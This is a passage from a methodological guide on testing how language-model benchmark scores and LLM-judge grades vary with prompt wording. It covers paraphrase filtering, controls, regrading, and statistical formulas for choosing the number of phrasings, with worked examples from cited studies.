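As the last row of the table shows, the overlap rule penalises the short messages that real users send, because it divides by the length of the shorter text. Dividing by the length of the longer text would give 6/14, or 0.43, and the message would be kept, so this is the better choice for testers interested in real users.

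Other failures need different checks. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) audited 400 paraphrases from a model told to preserve every number. Thirteen had different numbers from the original, and six broke off mid-sentence. One replaced "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" with "the remaining 3", which solves part of the problem for the model under test. A short program that compares the numbers in the two texts would catch that paraphrase and the "14" in the fourth row of the table.

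Changes to technical terms are harder to catch. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a rewording turned "standard deviation" into "variance measure". These are different quantities (a standard deviation of 3 is a variance of 9), yet the model judging a sample of 50 such rewordings gave none of them either of the two lowest grades. *SPARTA* (2025) found that models acting as judges often accept paraphrases so abstract that they read like riddles, so it also discards paraphrases that a separate model scores as too far from the original in meaning. A rewrite can also change the strength of a claim, for example from "may cause" to "causes". *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) argues that a meaning check has to catch this regardless of the surrounding wording.

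A high similarity score is weak evidence that two prompts mean the same thing, because it can come from shared subject matter. The prompts in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had an average similarity of 0.93 out of 1, but people also judged whether each pair required the same task, which is a better test. A useful safeguard for such human checks is to include some bad paraphrases on purpose and verify that annotators mark them down, as Romanou and colleagues did with about 5% of the paraphrases they showed.

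### How many candidates to generate

Mizrahi and colleagues checked every automatic paraphrase of their instruction templates by hand. For simple language tasks, 2,186 of 2,429 were valid (90%), and for harder reasoning tasks 2,209 of 2,615 (84%). To end up with 20 valid phrasings, a tester needs on average

20 / 0.90 = 22.2 candidates, or 20 / 0.845 = 23.7

Generating 23 or 24 candidate phrasings would often leave the tester with fewer than 20 valid ones, because the number of valid ones varies by chance. If each candidate's validity is independent of the others', 25 candidates give at least a 95% chance of 20 or more valid ones at the higher validity rate, and 27 do so at the lower rate.

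These rates come from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and newer models are not necessarily better. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) checked 50 paraphrases from each of three models and found that 96% of GPT-OSS 20B's were equivalent to the original, compared with 78% of Qwen3 4B's and 62% of Gemma 3 27B's. At least 94% of each model's paraphrases were fluent, so fluency does not show that a paraphrase has kept the original meaning. At a 62% rate, getting 20 valid phrasings takes about 32 candidates on average. The overlap rule removes some as well, so 40 candidates is a sensible starting number.

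The amount of checking depends on whether the tester rewords a template or each question. One person can read twenty phrasings of a template in a few minutes. Writing twenty phrasings for each of 500 questions produces 10,000 texts, so automatic filters have to do most of the checking, and people can check only a sample.

Whether paraphrases need checking by hand also depends on how the tester will use the results. Mizrahi and colleagues found that removing the invalid paraphrases hardly changed the ranking of models, and concluded that manual checking may be unnecessary. That is reasonable for averages over many templates, but not for claims about single items, where one faulty phrasing can make a model look unreliable on a question it otherwise answers correctly.

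### Drawing the phrasings

The tester should draw the final phrasings at random from the accepted ones, before seeing how any model responds to them. A tester who picks them by hand may favour a conclusion, even unintentionally. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) studied using language models to label text for research, with at least five prompt wordings per task. Kishore cites its finding that about 31% of hypothesis tests led to wrong conclusions, depending on the configuration (which includes the model, settings and prompt). Random drawing also justifies using a standard error, which assumes that the phrasings are a sample from a larger population. If a third of users' messages are fragments, the tester can draw a third of the phrasings from the fragments.

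A benchmark's original wording shouldn't count as one of the randomly sampled phrasings. In a small test of four older OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues found that the original instructions scored higher than the estimated average of the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases.

The overlap rule of Faghih and colleagues compares each paraphrase only with the original, so two accepted paraphrases can be nearly identical to each other. The audit in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* found eight questions with identical rewordings.

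Suppose that 5 of 20 phrasings are so alike that they always get the same result, while the other 15 vary independently. If σ² is the variance between phrasings, the variance of their average is

σ² × (5² + 15 × 1²) / 20² = σ² / 10

The 20 phrasings therefore give an average only as precise as 10 independent ones would. Deleting four of the five near-duplicates leaves 16 independent phrasings, which give a more precise average. To find near-duplicates, the tester can calculate the overlap between every pair of accepted phrasings and remove one from each pair with an overlap above 0.8.

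Prompts that look alike to a person can get different results from a model. In one example from Mizrahi and colleagues, replacing a full stop with a colon raised an older model's accuracy from 4% to 65%. Anyone studying such effects should test punctuation in a separate set, because mixing several punctuation variants of one sentence in with paraphrases gives that sentence too much weight.

### Adding controls

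The first control is the original prompt, repeated unchanged. Without it, random variation between runs can be mistaken for sensitivity to wording. *PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) used a language model at temperature zero to score reviews of scientific papers, and ranked six kinds of reviewer, five automated and one human. On the novelty measure, the ranking from paraphrased scoring prompts had a Kendall's tau of only 0.2 with the original ranking, but running the original prompts again gave a tau of −0.2. Both figures are rough, because with only six kinds of reviewer each reversed pair lowers tau by 0.13, but there is no sign that the paraphrases disturbed the ranking more than a plain repeat did.

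For the date question, the tester might run the original wording 20 times and each of 20 phrasings once. If the model answers "15" in all 20 runs of the original but for only 12 of the phrasings, wording is the likely cause. If it also answers "15" in only 12 runs of the original, there is no evidence that wording matters.

The second control is a few phrasings that deliberately change the question's meaning. For example, changing "counting both dates" to "counting only the first date" changes the correct answer from 15 to 14. A model that still answers 15 has ignored the clause, so its consistent answers to the other phrasings don't prove that it understood them. *GLARE* (2026) describes this kind of false robustness in a simple program that matches questions against fixed patterns. Dropping words from the questions hardly affected the program, which the paper calls "merely deafness to syntax".

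Requests that a model should refuse are useful for the same reason. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) tested whether small models could turn operators' requests into precise service targets and reject the invalid ones, using 716 requests and three rewordings of each. Rewording lowered the rejection rate for invalid requests in 15 of 16 configurations, by up to 18.8 percentage points, which a set with only valid requests would not have shown.

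The tester should score the changed-meaning controls against their own correct answers and leave them out of the average over phrasings.

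## Checking the grader before blaming the model

A model's score also depends on the grader, which marks each answer and may be a matching rule, a person or another language model. Rephrasing a prompt can lead the model to give the same correct answer in a different form. If the grader doesn't recognise that form, the score falls, which can look like a drop in the model's ability.

Here are four invented answers to the date question, all of them correct, with the marks that three simple rules would give.

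| Phrasing | Answer | Whole answer must be "15" | First number must be 15 | Last number must be 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | Right | Right | Right |
| B | The booking covers fifteen days. | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| C | 15 days (3 March – 17 March) | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| D | From 3 March to 17 March is 15 days. | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The model scores one out of four under the first rule and two out of four under each of the other two. A tester who used any of these rules would conclude that wording affects whether the model can count days.

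### How correct answers lose marks

Some matching rules give partial credit for shared words. A common one for NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about stories, ignores punctuation and articles and then calculates

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference answer)

If the reference is "50 years" and the model answers "Fifty years", F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5, so a correct answer gets half marks. A template that encouraged digits would double the score on that question. Scoring rules can also give credit for wrong answers. In an example from *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024), the correct answer is 2 and the model writes "On day 2, Sally bought 9 dolls". The rule extracts the 2 and marks the answer right.

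Log-likelihood scoring, a common method for multiple-choice questions, does not use a written answer at all. A program looks up how probable the model considers each option as a continuation of the prompt, and counts the most probable option as the model's choice. (The log-likelihood is the logarithm of that probability.)

Suppose a template asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option B", and the grading program records whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the next token. A model about to follow the instruction might give "I" a probability of 0.97, A 0.004 and B 0.003. The program would record A, although the model was about to write "I have chosen option B". If the template ended with "Final answer:" instead, the next token would probably be the letter itself, and the program would record B.

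### How much sensitivity comes from the grader

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from such errors. They tested four small open models and three commercial ones on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They graded answers with the usual automatic methods, where these existed, and also with an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader). The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer.

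The difference was dramatic on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25%, which is what guessing gives, to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 0.28. With the judge it was 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, which must be a mistake, because 12 scores with that range have a standard deviation of at least 0.035.)

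Rankings became more stable too. The next table gives the average Spearman correlation between the rankings that different templates produced.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Usual method | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

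On MATH, a set of competition problems, the automatic method did as well as the judge. The method extracts the final answer, simplifies it and checks whether it is mathematically equivalent to the reference, so it accepts 0.5 when the reference is 1/2. A careful rule can therefore be enough for grading, at least where answers have a definite form.

Hua and colleagues concluded that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. Their results support this for average scores, with two reservations. First, on the multiple-choice benchmarks, the comparison changed both the grader and the material being graded, because log-likelihood scoring used the model's probabilities while the judge read the model's written answers. Second, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rankings still varied a lot between templates. The average correlation between rankings was 0.50.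 Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four lowers the correlation to 0.8, so templates often disagreed by more than one swap.

The paper's own human labels show that the conclusion fails for individual items. For each benchmark, three students marked every answer that one model gave to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The table shows how often all 12 answers to a question got the same mark.

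| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

The template therefore changed whether the answer was correct on 27% of questions overall and on 48% for GPQA Diamond. Rigid grading can't explain this, because people marked the answers, and the models ran with settings meant to remove random sampling. Many questions were unstable even allowing for three caveats. A question counts as unstable if just one of the 12 templates changes the result. GPQA Diamond had only 50 questions, so its stable share, 52%, could easily be 40% or 65%. On MATH, the templates also came with different worked examples.

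Stable averages are compatible with this. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and on 14% of them, the share for ARC-Challenge, the model has an independent 50% chance of answering correctly under each template. The standard deviation of the average score across templates would be √(140 × 0.25) / 1,000, or about 0.006. That is close to the 0.005 for Gemma 2, so the small variation in its average is not evidence that its answers to individual questions were stable. This fits Faghih and colleagues' finding that gains and losses cancelled out.

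### The judge's own prompt

An LLM judge also works from a prompt, and its marks can change with the wording. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied errors in models' explanations of their moral judgments about pictures. They tested the judge's prompt separately from the prompt that produced the explanations. When they changed the explanation prompt, the share of GPT-5.2's explanations with an error ranged from 19% to 26%. With 50 scenarios per prompt, chance could account for that difference.

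They then changed the judge's prompt while keeping the same set of explanations, which contained known errors. The share of missing steps that the judge caught ranged from 31% to 90%, depending on the prompt. The prompts differed in substance. One asked only whether there was an error, another defined the types of error, and a third told the judge to look for missing steps. The third also raised the false alarm rate on sound explanations from 20% to 50%. Park and colleagues point out that changing the answering prompt can show something about the model under test, while changing the judge's prompt shows something about the judge. A tester who changes both at once can't tell which change affected the score.

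*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* isolates the effect of the judge prompt's wording. The team took judge prompts for six kinds of task, including checking answers against a reference and rating dialogue and summaries, and had a model reword each one four ways. Five judge models then applied all the original and reworded prompts to material from 12 datasets, at a temperature close to zero.

The study measures agreement with a kappa statistic, which discounts the agreement that would occur by chance:

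κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two wordings of the grading prompt each pass 90% of answers and give the same mark 90% of the time, chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9² + 0.1²), so kappa (κ) is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Kappa can therefore be low even when most marks match.

When the team repeated the same judge prompt five times, agreement (κ) was 0.89. When they reworded the prompt, κ averaged 0.40 across judge models and tasks. The abstract's comparison with people uses a lower overall figure, 0.24, but the breakdown by model and task is easier to interpret. Checking whether an answer was supported by evidence was the most stable task, at 0.69, and rating the overall quality of dialogue was among the least stable, at 0.26.

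For comparison, ten people who rated 650 examples using the same reworded instructions had a κ of 0.80. Rewording lowered the judges' agreement by roughly 0.5, compared with about 0.1 for human annotators in earlier studies. But repeating an unchanged judge prompt at a temperature of 0.7 brought κ down to 0.39, so random sampling can lower agreement as much as rewording.

The wording of the judge prompt sometimes changed which model ranked first. The team ranked four models with each of the five judge prompts, using 100 examples per task. On one question-answering task, the average Kendall's tau between rankings was only 0.18, and GPT-4o placed from first to third. On one dialogue task, all five rankings were identical. If the models on the first task were nearly equal in quality, small changes in the scores would have been enough to reorder them.

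Combining the five judge prompts brought the scores closer to human ratings. On three datasets, scores from the original judge prompt correlated with human ratings at 0.42 to 0.49, while the average over five prompts correlated at 0.54 to 0.55. Keeping only scores that more than half of the prompts agreed on gave correlations of up to 0.63, but this method drops every item without a majority, and those are likely to be the hard ones, so the gain from averaging is the fairer figure. The team did not compare averaging with five runs of one prompt, so part of that gain may come from judging each answer five times rather than from varying the wording.

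Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separated wording from the judge's own noise more carefully. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two wordings, and ran each wording twice. One pair asked whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate", with a yes-or-no answer both times. The cost of rewording is then

agreement between repeats of one wording − agreement between the two wordings

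The average drop was 3 percentage points for choosing the more relevant of two passages, 5 for choosing the better of two responses, 6 for judging facts and 18 for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Most of the changes in coherence ratings were by one point, and when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the scale to high or low, the drop shrank to 7 points. They did not have anyone independently confirm that the paired instructions asked for the same judgment. Still, these results are much milder than a fall in κ from 0.89 to 0.40 might suggest, and they support using yes-or-no questions instead of fine scales where either would work.

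Strong judges can also give stable average scores. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), the average scores given by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as judges varied by less than one point across three prompts. But as with the models under test, individual marks can still vary when the average is stable.

### A regrading procedure

The tester should save every raw answer in full, with the exact prompt, model version and settings. The tester can then change the grader without rerunning the model, which would introduce new random variation. Recording why each answer failed also helps. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers, outputs from which the program couldn't extract an answer, and requests that crashed or timed out. If extraction fails often under one phrasing but rarely under the others, the tester should check the grader first.

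Next, a second grader marks the same answers. It should work differently from the first, so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes. An LLM judge and a matching rule are good checks on each other. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), human checks showed that an LLM judge was too generous on multiple-choice questions. The team switched to a rule that looked for the chosen letter, and the rule failed to find one in only 1.5% of 345,600 responses.

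The second grader should check every answer, including those marked right. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* sent only the answers marked wrong to a second model, so regrading could raise a score but never lower it. The paper reports few wrongly accepted answers, but a tester can't assume that in advance.

Suppose a grading rule gives a model's answers 72%, 71%, 55% and 73% on four phrasings, and the second grader gives the same answers 74%, 73%, 73% and 74%. The rule probably caused the low score on the third phrasing. If the second grader also gives about 55% on that phrasing, the model probably did worse on it.

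The tester then reads every item whose mark differs between graders or between phrasings. One answer is enough to show which grader was wrong. If the marks differ between phrasings, the tester has to compare the answers and decide whether the content changed or only its form. When thousands of items have differing marks, a random sample is enough to estimate an average, but any claim about a particular item requires checking that item. A few answers whose marks agree are also worth reading, because both graders can be wrong about the same answer.

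If the final grader is an LLM judge, the last step is to vary the wording of its prompt while keeping the answers and the judge model fixed. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that a fully reworded judge prompt is a new instrument, so they test only typing errors, line breaks and synonyms. That is reasonable for checking one settled prompt, but a tester who could just as well have chosen another wording needs to know whether the choice affected the grades. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes that repeating one fixed prompt can't show this.

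Unchanged repeats are still needed as a baseline, just as they are for the model under test. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' saved answers to 500 difficult requests. Rerunning the same judge prompt at temperature zero moved the overall score by about one point, yet it changed the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) on 21.2% of requests. A second prompt, which put accuracy first, changed 26.9% of outcomes compared with the original, and 19.3% changed when Yorke reran it. The part due to the new instructions is therefore

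26.9 − (21.2 + 19.3) / 2 ≈ 6.7 percentage points

The new prompt also changed the criteria, so the 6.7 points are not purely an effect of wording. The same calculation still works for paraphrases.

Outputs from the judge that the program can't read need to be counted separately. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, the judge gave no readable mark for 30 of 210 responses. It was 92.8% accurate on the other 180. Its accuracy over all 210 was 85.2% if the 30 were counted as rejections and 79.5% if they were counted as errors.

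The tester can use each judge wording to recalculate the score gap between the prompt phrasings. If the third phrasing scores lower under every judge wording, and people who read a sample of the answers agree that they are worse, the model did answer that phrasing worse. A gap that appears under only one judge wording is not yet evidence that the model answered worse.

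## Choosing the number of phrasings

The number of phrasings a test needs depends on how much scores vary between phrasings, how precise the result has to be, and whether the tester wants an average or is looking for rare failures. One phrasing can be enough when wording hardly affects the average, while other tests need 35 or several hundred. A small pilot test provides the figures needed to calculate the number.

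### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose a tester runs N items under each of K templates, R times each, and averages all the scores. If the items and templates are random samples from larger populations, the variance of that average is

item variance / N + phrasing variance / K + interaction variance / (N × K) + run variance / (N × K × R)

and its square root is the standard error. The four quantities on top are called variance components. Item variance is large when some items are much harder than others. Phrasing variance is large when some templates raise or lower the score across the whole benchmark. Interaction variance comes from templates that help on some items and hurt on others, and run variance comes from different answers to an identical prompt. (The earlier three-part split of the variance counted phrasing and interaction variance together.) Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement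 Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses the same formula with extra terms for temperature and for the choice of model.

Only K, the number of phrasings, divides the phrasing variance, so adding items or runs can't reduce its contribution to the error. In an invented example, a model with about 70% accuracy has variance components of 0.12 for items, 0.0009 for phrasing (a standard deviation of 3 percentage points), 0.04 for the interaction and 0.05 for runs.

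| Items | Phrasings | Runs | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 3.6 points |
| 500 | 1 | 10 | 5,000 | 3.5 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 3.1 points |
| 500 | 10 | 1 | 5,000 | 1.9 points |

Ten times as many runs barely changed the standard error, and ten times as many items reduced it only modestly. With a single template, it would stay at 3 points even with a million items.

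A confidence interval that leaves out the phrasing term becomes more misleading as the benchmark grows, because it narrows around one template's score. In a test that used models to rate political ideology, Messing found that 95% intervals based on a single setup contained the target value only 49% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that allowed for the other sources of error.

The formula changes when the tester rewords each question separately, because all the effects of wording then shrink as N grows. With the same components, 500 questions with one random rewording each would give a standard error of about 2.1 points, compared with 3.6 for a single template. Drawing a random template for each question has the same effect, though the tester then learns little about how any one template performs.

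### Which terms belong in the formula

The item term belongs in the calculation only if the result is meant to apply to new questions. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so the item term drops out. In the design with 10 phrasings, this lowers the standard error from 1.9 points to 1.0.

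The usual standard error across items is meant for accuracy on the wider population of questions (generalized accuracy). NIST notes that it makes confidence intervals too wide for accuracy on the benchmark's own questions (benchmark accuracy). Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

By the same reasoning, a company with one fixed prompt can drop the phrasing term, but a researcher who chose one of many reasonable templates has to keep it.

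### Subtracting the noise

To estimate the phrasing variance, a tester compares the average scores of several templates. But those averages would differ somewhat even if no template were better than another. When all the templates use the same items, the variance between their averages is approximately

phrasing variance + (interaction variance + run variance / R) / N

With the components above, 100 items and one run, the second part is (0.04 + 0.05) / 100 = 0.0009. This noise alone would give the template averages a standard deviation of 3 points. If the observed standard deviation is 4.2 points, the phrasing variance is about 4.2² − 3² = 8.6 squared points, or a standard deviation of 2.9 points. A tester who skipped the subtraction would overstate the standard deviation due to phrasing by almost half.

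The tester can estimate the noise from the same table of results. They subtract the item's average and the template's average from each cell, then add back the overall average. The sum of the squares of what remains, divided by (N − 1)(K − 1), estimates the interaction variance plus 1/R of the run variance. Dividing this estimate by N gives the noise in a template's average.

In the invented table with five items and four phrasings, the calculation gives 2.10 / 12 = 0.175, and dividing by the five items gives 0.035. Noise alone should therefore give the column averages a standard deviation of about 19 points, yet all four were exactly 72%. Subtracting 0.035 from the observed variance of zero gives a negative number, which testers normally treat as zero, but five items are far too few to establish whether the templates differ.

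The subtraction matters most when the pilot and the main test differ in size. If both use the same items and the same number of runs, the tester should use the unadjusted standard deviation to choose K, because averaging over more phrasings reduces the noise too. If the main test has more items, the tester should subtract the pilot's noise and add back the smaller noise expected in the main test.

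### Calculating K

The phrasings' contribution to the standard error is the standard deviation between template averages divided by √K. For a 95% interval, the number of phrasings needed for a given margin is therefore

K = (1.96 × SD / margin)²

rounded up. For a margin of 1 percentage point, the results are as follows.

| SD between template averages | Phrasings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1 |
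| 3 points | 35 |
| 28 points | About 3,000 |

The top and bottom rows use the standard deviations that Hua and colleagues measured for Gemma 2 on the same science questions, with an LLM judge and with log-likelihood scoring. A tester who sees a standard deviation of 28 points should fix the grader before adding phrasings. Averaging over 3,000 templates would give a precise score, but that score would still be too low if the grader kept rejecting correct answers.

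The margin has a large effect on the number of phrasings needed because the formula squares it. With a standard deviation of 3 points, a margin of 2 points requires 9 phrasings and a margin of 3 points requires 4.

Suppose the pilot had 100 items and an observed standard deviation of 4.2 points, and the main test will have 2,000 items. Using 4.2 in the formula gives 68 phrasings. However, the observed variance is 17.6 squared points, of which 9 is noise and only 8.6 comes from phrasing. With 2,000 items, the noise falls to 0.45, so the total variance is about 9.1 and the standard deviation is about 3 points. At that standard deviation, 35 phrasings are enough.

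This margin covers only the uncertainty from phrasings, including noise. If the result is meant to apply to new questions, uncertainty about the items may be much larger. In the example with 500 items, the item term alone gives a margin of 3.0 points. Increasing the number of phrasings from 10 to 35 narrows the overall margin only from 3.7 to 3.2 points, and takes 17,500 calls instead of 5,000. Using the same 17,500 calls to test 1,750 items with 10 phrasings each would narrow the margin to 2.5 points.

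To compare two models, the tester should use the same phrasings for both and calculate the difference between their scores on each one. The SD in the formula is then the standard deviation of those differences. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8, the differences have a standard deviation of 1.9 points and 14 phrasings are enough. If the scores are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the differences is 4.2 points and the tester needs 70 phrasings.

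### How large a pilot has to be

A pilot with a few phrasings gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The next table uses a pilot estimate of 3 points, which implies 35 phrasings, and assumes that template averages follow a normal distribution.

| Phrasings in the pilot | 95% interval for the true SD, as a multiple of the estimate | Phrasings the main test might need |
|---|---|---|
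| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 13 to 286 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 17 to 116 |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 20 to 74 |
| 30 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 22 to 63 |

A pilot with five phrasings can hardly show whether a test needs few phrasings or very many. Assuming a normal distribution is also optimistic. If most templates score alike and one in twenty fails badly, a pilot of five will probably include none of the bad ones and greatly underestimate the spread.

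The same problem appears in Kishore's tutorial on using models to score writing. With four wordings of the scoring instructions, Kishore estimates a variance of 0.053 between prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. The tutorial recommends six to ten checked paraphrases for a more stable estimate. This would help, but the table suggests that even ten leave a wide range.

Messing recommends smaller pilots, with at least 30 items, three phrasings and five runs, or about 450 calls. In simulations of pilots this size, the average estimate of prompt sensitivity was less than 4% from the true value. But overestimates and underestimates cancel in an average, so a single pilot can still be far off. With three phrasings, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. A pilot that small is more useful for finding the largest source of error than for calculating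 K.

The results of a large pilot can count towards the main test if the tester drew the phrasings at random and keeps the same model, settings and grader.

### Looking for rare failures

Some testers want to know whether any reasonable wording makes the model fail, for example by revealing private data. A precise average doesn't answer that. If a failure occurs under a share *f* of phrasings, the chance that K randomly drawn phrasings include at least one such phrasing is

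1 − (1 − *f*)ᴷ

A test needs 29 phrasings to have a 95% chance of revealing a failure that affects 10% of phrasings. It needs 59 if the failure affects 5%, and 299 if it affects 1%. A test with only ten phrasings would miss the first kind of failure about a third of the time.

When every phrasing passes, the formula also gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the share of phrasings that would fail. With 20 phrasings, the limit is 14%. For larger K, it is close to 3/K, so 100 passes rule out failure rates above about 3%.

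The formula treats each phrasing as either safe or faulty, but a faulty phrasing may fail in only some runs. Suppose 10% of phrasings are faulty and each of those fails half the time. A single run of a randomly chosen phrasing then has a 5% chance of failing, so the tester needs 59 phrasings with one run each. Running each phrasing five times reduces the number of phrasings to 30 but takes 150 calls. If the number of calls is the main constraint, new phrasings are better than repeats for finding a failure. Repeats are useful afterwards, to estimate how often a suspicious phrasing fails.

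Claims about how reliably a model answers one item also need many phrasings. The result for each phrasing is right or wrong, so the standard deviation can be as high as 50 points. In the worst case, estimating the share of correct answers to within 20 points takes 25 phrasings, and estimating it to within 10 points takes 97. For small samples or shares close to 0 or 100%, an exact interval for proportions is better than the approximation used here.

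### The ReliableEval procedure

*RELIABLEEVAL* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a four-step method for choosing K from observed results, without assuming that scores are normally distributed.

1. The tester chooses an acceptable margin and the probability of exceeding it. Lior and colleagues use 0.01 (1 percentage point) and 0.1.
2. The tester defines the set of allowed changes. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, these were the wording of the instruction, the order of the answers, the labels on the answers (such as letters or Roman numerals) and the separators between them.
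3. A reference model answers the benchmark under 100 random combinations of these changes. The tester then draws many smaller sets of each size from the 100 and measures how far each set's average is from the average of all 100. The required number is the smallest size at which the 95th percentile of those distances is no more than 0.01.
4. The tester draws that many phrasings at random, runs every model on all of them, and reports the average and the spread.

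The variances that Lior and colleagues report can be used to estimate how many phrasings are needed. Although the chosen probability was 0.1, the cut-off at the 95th percentile of absolute distances lets only 5% of sets exceed the margin, so the multiplier is again about 1.96. For Llama 3.3 70B, their reference model, this gives about 4 phrasings on SimpleQA, 8 on MMLU and 28 on GPQA Diamond.

The number of phrasings would be 39 instead of 28 if they came from an unlimited supply. Sets drawn without replacement from the same 100 phrasings become more like the whole pool as they grow, and a set of all 100 matches it. The procedure measures distance from the pool's average, which differs from the average over all reasonable phrasings. For a set of size *n*, drawing without replacement from the pool multiplies the variance of the set's average by (100 − *n*) / 99. The next table applies this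 correction to the reported variances on GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Variance | Needed, pool of 100 | Needed, unlimited supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 0.0003 | 11 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0004 | 14 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0009 | 26 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0010 | 28 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0051 | 67 | 196 |

The two numbers are almost the same for stable models, but for DeepSeek-V3 the larger is nearly three times the smaller. A tester who cares only about those 100 prompts can use the smaller number, but a claim about reasonable phrasings in general requires the larger one.

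The table also shows that the number of phrasings chosen for one model can be too small for another. With the 28 phrasings from Llama 3.3 70B, the margin for DeepSeek-V3 would be about 2.6 points instead of 1. Lior and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B needed more phrasings than Llama 3.3 70B, so a small model can give a safe number for a larger one in the same family. But it is still safer to check the spread for every model once its results are in.

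The procedure also applies the 0.01 margin to the variance, but this rules out almost no bad estimates. The largest variance in the study was 0.0051, so even an estimate of zero would pass. To report the spread accurately, a tester needs a separate target, such as an error of no more than a quarter of the standard deviation, which takes about 30 phrasings.

### Phrasings, judges or runs

When an LLM judge marks the answers, a tester with a fixed budget can use more phrasings of the judge's prompt, more judge models or more runs. The tester can compare these options with generalizability theory, which Kishore uses. The tester first runs a pilot to estimate how much variance each source of error adds, then calculates how reliable the scores would be under different designs.

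In Kishore's example, the aim is to tell good pieces of writing from weaker ones, so real differences between the pieces are the signal and everything that changes their order is error. With K prompts, M judge models and R runs,

reliability = signal / (signal + prompt error / K + model error / M + joint error / (K × M) + run error / (K × M × R))

Prompt error (0.052) arises when a change of wording raises the scores of some pieces of writing relative to others, and model error (0.154) arises when a change of judge does. Joint error (0.072) comes from particular combinations of prompt and judge. The fourth error (0.108) is divided by the number of runs. The signal is 1.089. For one prompt, one judge and five runs, the errors add up to 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108/5 = 0.300, so the reliability is 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.300) = 0.78.

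| Prompts | Judge models | Runs | Calls per piece of writing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

Repeating one setup helped least. Agreement between its runs was already 0.93, but errors that recur in every run don't lower that figure. For the same number of calls, using two prompts with two judges was better than using four prompts with one judge.

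These data are simulated, and Kishore chose the variances for illustration. The example shows how the method works, but it is not evidence that judges matter more than prompts in practice.

In Messing's safety test, three judge models decided whether 141 real responses from four models were safe, using five wordings of the judging instructions, three temperatures and eight runs, for 50,760 calls in all. About 44% of the variance came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and under 5% came from the wording of the instructions. Compared with one wording and one judge, using three wordings and three judges with no repeats would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many calls. Using five wordings and eight runs would cut it by only another 3% and require 120 times as many calls as the one-wording, one-judge design.

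That is fairly strong evidence for adding a second or third judge before adding many wordings, at least in safety tests like this one. The exact percentages are less dependable. A language model wrote the rewordings, and instructions written by people might vary more. About 94% of the judgments were "safe", so a small number of borderline responses produced most of the disagreement. The share due to judges disagreeing about particular responses also ranged from 24% to 61%, depending on which three judges Messing used.

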